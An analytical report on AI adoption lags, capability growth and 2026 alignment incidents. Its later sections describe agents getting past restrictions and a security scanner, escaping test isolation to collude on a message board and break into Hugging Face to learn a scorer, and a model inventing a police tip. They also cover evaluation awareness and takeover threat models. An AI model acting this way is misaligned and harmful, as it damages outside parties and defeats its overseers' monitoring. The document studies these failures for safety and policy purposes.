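The closest evidence on delegation concerns AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of a job by themselves. When the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed managers and staff in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was "scaling" agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. But an organisation can scale an agent while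 an employee still approves everything it does, so these figures don't give a date for unsupervised delegation.

### The comparison with the personal computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, is the best-known comparison with older technologies. They surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans aged 18 to 64 and compared the results with older surveys of computer and internet use. They counted the years since each technology reached the mass market: 2022 for generative AI, with ChatGPT; 1981 for the computer, with IBM's PC; and 1995 for the internet, when it opened fully to commercial traffic.

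By August 2024, nearly 40% of these adults had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point with data. The gap was much smaller at work. About 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, while about a quarter used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer.

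Bick and his colleagues put overall use at 54.6% in August 2025, but they had revised their method since 2024, so the rise over that period is only approximate. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that use at work in their survey was about 41% by November 2025.

Adoption figures can overstate routine use because they include occasional users. In late 2024, only 23% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. The 1984 survey did not require frequent use either, but an office worker with a computer on the desk probably used it most days. Buying a computer was also a commitment, since an IBM model cost more than $1,500 in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned.

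Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* has the same problem. It found that 64% of adults had used AI tools in the past month, and calculated that AI had spread about four times as fast as mobile phones did in the 1990s. Both comparisons are good evidence that people tried AI unusually quickly, but much weaker evidence that they came to depend on it unusually quickly.

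### Daily use at work

The polling company Gallup has the best series on how often employees use AI. It surveys a random sample of American workers, more than 23,000 in some rounds, and counts as a user anyone who uses AI in their role "a few times a year or more". The latest figures in the table come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The figures from mid-2025 to mid-2026 come from Andy Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. The 2023 figure is from Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

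| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2023 | 21% | – | – |
| Second quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use is 44% in the technology industry, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Computers also spread unevenly, and their use levelled off at a little over half of all workers.

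The date when daily use of AI will reach 50% depends heavily on the level where use stops growing. A logistic curve through the August 2025 and August 2026 figures reaches 50% in late 2029 if use levels off at 100%, and around the start of 2031 if it levels off at 60%. A straight line through the same figures reaches 50% in 2032. If fewer than half of jobs give people a reason to use AI every day, daily use will never reach 50%.

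### One Census question with three wordings

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses. Until November 2025, its main question about AI was whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

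The Bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the first result was 17.3% and that the share had reached 24.6% by early October 2026. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, it was 40.7%. A forecaster who joined the old and new series would see adoption rise by about seven percentage points in a few weeks, mostly because the question changed.

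*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of businesses use AI, according to the survey's latest figure, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Another 13.9% of businesses don't know whether they use it. That share rose after 19 October 2026, when the survey, following a presidential order, began calling the technology "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established a link. If the 25.0% and 13.9% figures come from the same survey round, about 29% of the businesses that gave a definite answer use AI.

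The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%, according to a government working paper cited by TechInformed. More recently, firms have slightly underestimated their use, which is now 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier. They have been worse at predicting the consequences of using AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

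### Why the surveys disagree

At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, and a survey by Bick and his colleagues found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of senior business leaders, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helps to run, put AI use at 78%. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the first survey counts firms, the second counts people, and the third weights each firm by its number of employees.

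The same economy can have different rates of AI use, depending on what is counted. Suppose a hypothetical economy has 90 firms with 10 employees each that don't use AI, and 10 firms with 1,000 employees each that do. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but they employ 92% of the workers. If a third of the staff at the large firms use it themselves, 31% of all workers do.

Weighting by employees explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies the same kind of weighting to the Census data, and the result rises only from 18% to 32%, far short of 78%. The rest must come from differences in the samples, questions and respondents. An executive asked about AI anywhere in the company may say yes because of one pilot project, while an owner filling in the Census form can count only use from the last two weeks. Some employees also use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge.

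The high adoption figures include many firms that use AI only lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

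McKinsey reports one of the highest figures, with nearly nine in ten respondents saying their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function. More than a third of respondents who gave their organisation's size worked for one with revenue above $1 billion, though such organisations are a tiny fraction of all firms. Even in this group of heavy users, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots rose from 38% to 44%, and 80% of respondents who used AI said it improved their own productivity.

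A flat 37% is weak evidence that AI adds nothing to profit, because respondents were estimating the effect and competition can lead firms to pass savings on to customers. But the figure fits what happened with factory motors and computers, where individual machines worked well long before whole firms gained much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far.

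### Ability measured by the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can finish. It introduced the measure in a 2025 paper by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and several colleagues. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers record how long skilled people take over each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore means five hours of human work, however long the model takes.

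The fitted curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which gives:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the original paper. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes about five doublings, or one every four months over the 20 months, which is close to the paper's estimate even though the tasks have changed.

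The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the recorded human times were consistently too long or too short, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

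A 50% success rate is also far too low for many firms. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a b of about 0.53, and extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about nine seconds. A few faulty test tasks would be enough to distort the 99% figure, so it shouldn't be taken literally, but the fall from 14.5 hours to about an hour is large enough to matter without it.

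Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the work and how much harm a failure does. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on a task that takes a programmer 27 hours, and a programmer can tell in one hour whether an attempt worked. If attempts are independent, success takes two attempts on average, so two hours of checking replace 27 hours of work. If checking takes as long as the task, or a failed attempt deletes a customer's records, the same model is useless.

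Models also do worse on work that needs judgement than on code that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolates from METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates METR horizons from a different index of model ability. The gap is still a good reason not to assume that the test results describe ordinary work.

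### Ability beside use

Time horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months. In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who use AI daily at work grew from 10% to 16%. These measures have different units, so one can't be converted into the other, but the ability of the best models is clearly changing much faster than most people's working habits.

Nobody can yet measure the lag for an ability that a model first demonstrated in 2026. If a public model first completed a 27-hour task in November, anyone measuring in December would know only that the lag to 10% use will be at least a few weeks. Averaging only the new abilities that have already spread would make the lag look too short, as with other recent technologies.

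Gallup and the Census Bureau ask about AI in general, so the 16% combines uses of abilities that models first showed at many different times since 2020. To measure the lag for day-long software projects, researchers would have to ask programmers repeatedly, over years, how often they delegate such projects to AI.

By March 2025, models could finish hour-long software tasks about half the time. Some 15 months later, about two in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations were scaling coding agents. This suggests, as a rough estimate, that adoption among large, enthusiastic organisations took little more than a year to reach 10%, though the respondents were not reporting on unsupervised work or on tasks of any particular length.

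Language models are used most deeply inside the companies that build them, where engineers can also work with a model before its release. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This estimate measures the effect of the tools, not the share of staff using them, so it doesn't fit in the table of adoption lags. Anthropic also has expert users and a lot of work that computers can check, so an insurance company may not see the same effect for many years, even with the same model.

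### What speeds adoption up and what holds it back

Chatbots spread quickly because users needed no new equipment. Most already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, and the model ran on the provider's machines. In 1995, by contrast, a family that wanted to go online often had to buy a computer first.

Improvements also reach existing customers almost at once. A factory owner who had installed group drive had to pay for new motors to get unit drive, but a firm that subscribed to a chatbot in 2024 could get a much better model in 2026 through the same account. New abilities can therefore reach many users without any of them having to decide again to adopt the technology.

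AI can do part of its own installation, because coding agents can now write some of the connections to stock records and payment systems. Having to build such connections slowed businesses' deeper use of the internet. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with a coding agent. This figure doesn't measure how much faster AI gets installed, but it shows that some firms already trust agents with this kind of software.

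Giving agents access to data is harder to speed up. An agent that handles billing complaints needs to read customers' accounts and perhaps change them, so managers have to decide what it may see and do. Old computer systems may have no safe way to give it that access. ITPro reports that Accenture found many companies adopt AI without modernising their underlying systems, and that changes to procedures lag behind the tools.

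Reorganisation takes time too. Gallup found that only 14% of employees at organisations that have introduced AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. McKinsey identified 6% of its survey respondents as "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may have caused the profits, but well-run companies may also be better both at redesigning work and at profiting from AI.

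Liability gives people a reason to keep checking an AI's work even when it is usually right. An accountant who signs a client's tax return remains responsible for its errors, so it may be sensible to read every line, even if this uses up much of the time the AI saved. Running costs also matter, since an agent may process a lot of text on a long job. One in five McKinsey respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs.

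### A hypothetical prescribing rule

Regulation can directly set how quickly an AI capability comes into use. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Supervision loosens in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

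The rule ties autonomy to the number of new patients instead of to a date. With ten new patients a day, the system would leave the first stage after 10 days and the second after 50, but with one a day it would take 100 and 500 days. A better model would shorten either stage only if it attracted more patients.

The thresholds also limit how rare an error the reviews can detect. If physicians find no serious error in 500 independent cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. A state that wanted the same confidence about rarer and more serious errors would need many more patients in each stage, which would lengthen the lag.

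### How long before anyone can download it

Adoption surveys count how many people use AI, but some risks depend more on who can get access to a given ability. That access depends partly on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission.

The best open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, so an ability usually appears in closed models first. The delay before an open-weight model matches it is separate from the lag to routine use, and may vary by ability.

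If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model three months behind would have a horizon a little over half as long as the leading model's, and a model six months behind would have one less than a third as long. The gap is counted from the public release of a closed model, so it leaves out the time the developer had the ability before then. Large models need expensive computers, so many people cannot run them at home, though they can rent the machines.

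This interval matters because a developer can monitor a model on its own servers for misuse and change or withdraw it, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the interval is only a few months, a determined criminal group could have an ability soon after its first public release, while fewer than a tenth of firms use it.

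## Failures that appeared before release, in tests and internal use

Several serious alignment failures became known in 2026 while only developers and official testers were running the models. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used.

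| Case | What the system was doing | Who noticed | After how long | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Research and test tasks inside the company | OpenAI | OpenAI gave no dates | A limited group of staff, number not given |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | A cybersecurity test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days, then 9 days | A small number of staff (main model) |
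| False tip to police | Made-up tasks on random web pages | Anthropic | 72 days | Any customer |

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed.

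In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access, then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the restriction. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on it. Confusion could explain why the model followed the wrong instruction, but getting past a restriction to do so is closer to a habit that nobody intended.

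On another task, the model searched for other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and then restored limited access. The replay is fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the same kind of incident and the next failure may look different.

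OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. On the same day, its investigators linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in came from test runs with reduced safeguards, so the two findings are compatible, but the absence of serious circumvention in one part of the company was poor evidence about what was happening in another.

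### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents got round this isolation and communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

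METR concluded that the agents wanted to learn how ExploitGym was scored more than they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Both motives appear in the agents' written reasoning, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

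Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a very large allowance of computing time eventually had little choice but to cheat or give up, and these agents rarely gave up.

Warning signs appeared well before the break-in. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled that incident did not understand the significance of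 the message board.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. After a separate alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, which was 9 days after the break-in began, 23 days after the June alert and 69 days after the first note. As with the Therac-25 overdoses, somebody had seen part of the problem early, but the people who had to decide what to do didn't know enough about it.

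METR's evidence is good but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Outsiders have therefore checked the account of what the agents under investigation did, but the account of who noticed, and when, comes largely from OpenAI.

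### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different set of failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or a token, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given.

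The most widely reported case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The loose instructions were part of the cause, but Claude made up the sighting without being asked to.

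The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

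Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so this failure appeared in a test but not before release. A clearer example of a failure before release is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which gained unauthorised access to an outside company's systems in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic had records of the intrusion for about seven months but recognised it only in August, after an earlier search had missed them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

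### Long runs instead of many users

None of these failures required millions of users. OpenAI's two cases appeared alongside a new ability to work on a task for a long time. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and some were allowed far more than it offers to any customer. Training may also have taught the main model to probe forbidden parts of the system. During one training run that contributed to that model, such attempts became more frequent, and some earned a reward.

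The amount of use still mattered, but the developers generated it by running automated agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 1,200 on the message board were a few percent of the total. Someone watching ten agents would probably have seen no sign of the board.

The frequency of failure depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between 11% and 35%. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. By contrast, Anthropic's first search of its own cybersecurity tests covered about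 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The two results involve different models and different ways of counting, so they don't show a trend. They do show that a small test can reveal more than a much larger one if its conditions are better suited to exposing failures.

The police tip fits this pattern less well, because Haiku 4.5 is less capable than Anthropic's leading models and filling in a form takes little skill or time. As in the other cases, though, a model could act on the outside world with nobody checking each action. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more such failures across all the major AI developers. Other failures depend on the variety of people who use a model, and developers have found those only after release.

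### When a model suspects a test

Pre-release tests are most useful if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

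Suppose testers run 1,000 cases and see no misbehaviour. Ordinarily they could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model classifies 960 of the cases as likely tests, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are informative. The upper limit then rises to about 7%, even if those 40 cases are typical of ordinary use.

That is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. In Anthropic's own audit, tools that read a model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, and in 32% to 36% of transcripts for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on the model's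 behaviour.

A test may make a model look more or less dangerous than it will be after release. In the intrusions that Anthropic reported in September, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. A model that mistakes the real world for an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. Tests can also exaggerate the danger of a finished product. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. Test results therefore need to be reported with a description of the test conditions.

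### How long developers use a model before releasing it

Developers usually have a new model for weeks or months before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks. Anthropic had it available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

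The announcement did not give the public access to Mythos. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates the model's first internal use to 24 February and notes that the public still could not use it four months later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks and more than double in four months. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, so a forecast that counts from public release would have left it out.

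Laws regulate both the release of AI models and their internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for putting large models on the European market, including evaluations and risk assessments. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the two state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also cover internal use. Developers must plan how to manage the risks of internal use, and must report on their safeguards and the risks that remain.

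Duties to plan and report don't in themselves stop a company from using a model. Plans and reports are also limited by what the company knows. If OpenAI had written a risk report on 5 July, it might well have left out the message board, because the leaders handling the incident did not yet understand what the board meant. Reports are still valuable, since outsiders have few other ways to learn how a company uses an unreleased model.

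### Would delaying release make AI safer?

The AI Futures Project essay recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Its argument is about a future model that could take control from humans, for its own aims or on behalf of a small group.

Suppose a company uses a new model internally to do AI research, and that model builds a more capable successor. If the first model has bad aims, it may pass them on. A catastrophe might happen only after the successor's release, but the decisive mistake would have been handing the research to the first model. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be able to pass safety tests by pretending to have good aims, influence the release decision or escape. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful model.

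Delaying release has drawbacks too. It widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else has seen, so governments and outside researchers have less time to react, and it concentrates the most powerful systems in fewer hands. For models close to automating AI research entirely, the essay proposes releasing them publicly before using them internally for research, which reverses normal practice.

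The Hugging Face case partly supports this argument. Delaying public release would not have prevented the break-in, because the main model was never going to be released. The case is also a weak precedent for bad habits carrying over to later agents. The July agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while earlier agents were using a message board, and those agents built a new board after OpenAI had cleared the old one. But training had rewarded this habit by accident. The argument depends on a model deliberately shaping its successor, and no model did that here.

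The main reason to delay release is to prevent misuse. Once a dangerous ability is on public sale, criminals can try to use it that day, while a bank or hospital may need weeks to repair its systems. Staged access gives the model to selected defenders first. Release also lets competitors train on a model's outputs, which could shorten the few months' lead that closed models have over models anyone can download. The essay accepts much of this, but argues that while delay is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term, its effect is unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term, because society would be less prepared for a sudden jump. The essay suggests that faster AI research at other companies may be the biggest drawback of early release.

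The essay argues that staged access probably cannot keep most of the benefits of release, because a few selected partners learn much less about a model than the whole public does. OpenAI's first case is some evidence against this, since use by a small, monitored group revealed serious problems while the company could still withdraw the model. But such limited use would not have shown governments or the public what the model could do.

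The essay also lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the rules that could harmfully delay release, but both laws also impose duties on internal use, which weakens the complaint. The dispute means that forecasters are better off using the release date for misuse by outsiders and the date of internal use for the risk that a model corrupts its successors.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic has since introduced delays at three points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it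 will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

The pause on release is the most doubtful of these measures by the essay's reasoning, because the gap between internal and public models could grow during the pause. The 14-day wait applies at the point the essay treats as decisive, but it is short compared with the time developers have taken to notice failures. OpenAI took 9 days from the start of the break-in to recognise its own agents, which would just fit within the wait. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and about seven months to find the January intrusion. A two-week wait will help only if the company finds failures much faster than Anthropic did in those two cases.

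Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate the effect of the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). They estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. A small effect is plausible when one company delays one training run while its competitors and its own smaller experiments continue. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could still make the next model safer to use inside the company.

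## Failures that appeared only in mass use

Users hold far more conversations with a chatbot than testers can, so testers may never see a rare failure that thousands of users will. If a failure occurs with chance p in each conversation, and conversations are independent, then for n conversations:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 - (1 - p)^n

Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given conversation. A test of 10,000 conversations would reveal it about 1% of the time, and a test of a million would reveal it 63% of the time. Ten million conversations would produce about ten cases. Language models now receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At one billion a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times.

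If a test of n conversations finds no failures, the "rule of three" puts the true failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from setting the chance of finding no failures, (1 - p)^n, equal to 5%, where p is the failure rate. For small p this gives p ≈ ln 20 / n, and ln 20 is almost exactly 3. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in ten million conversations. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million conversations without a failure. Those conversations must also resemble real use, and the testers must be able to recognise the failure.

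### Forecasting from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Two refused requests may have very different elicitation probabilities, so even a test with no failures contains useful information.

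They found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. For example, if it is one in a million (10^-6) among 100 requests and one in 10,000 (10^-4) among 1,000, the size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase in requests would cut the exponent by another third, giving a probability of about one in 460 (10^-2.67) among 10,000 requests and about one in 60 among 100,000. In symbols, -ln(-ln p) rises linearly with ln n, where p is now the highest elicitation probability and n is the number of requests. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test and extended it.

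Most of their experiments concerned misuse. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures developers.

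A second set of experiments tested behavior closer to alignment failure. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, and looked for any that led it to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of such behavior were wrong by 0.05 on average. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently on a real task.

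The method has been checked only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many requests. It also assumes that people will make the same kinds of request after release. And it can't predict a failure nobody has thought of, because a developer has to know which behaviour to look for.

Angell and colleagues have since measured these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model requires. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and correct for how much more likely each answer is in that version, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a case. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least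 once in 10,000 attempts.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI now builds some of its tests from real usage. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, strips out identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Another model checks the new replies for bad behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the results from real use.

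According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least that factor between models, the method got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

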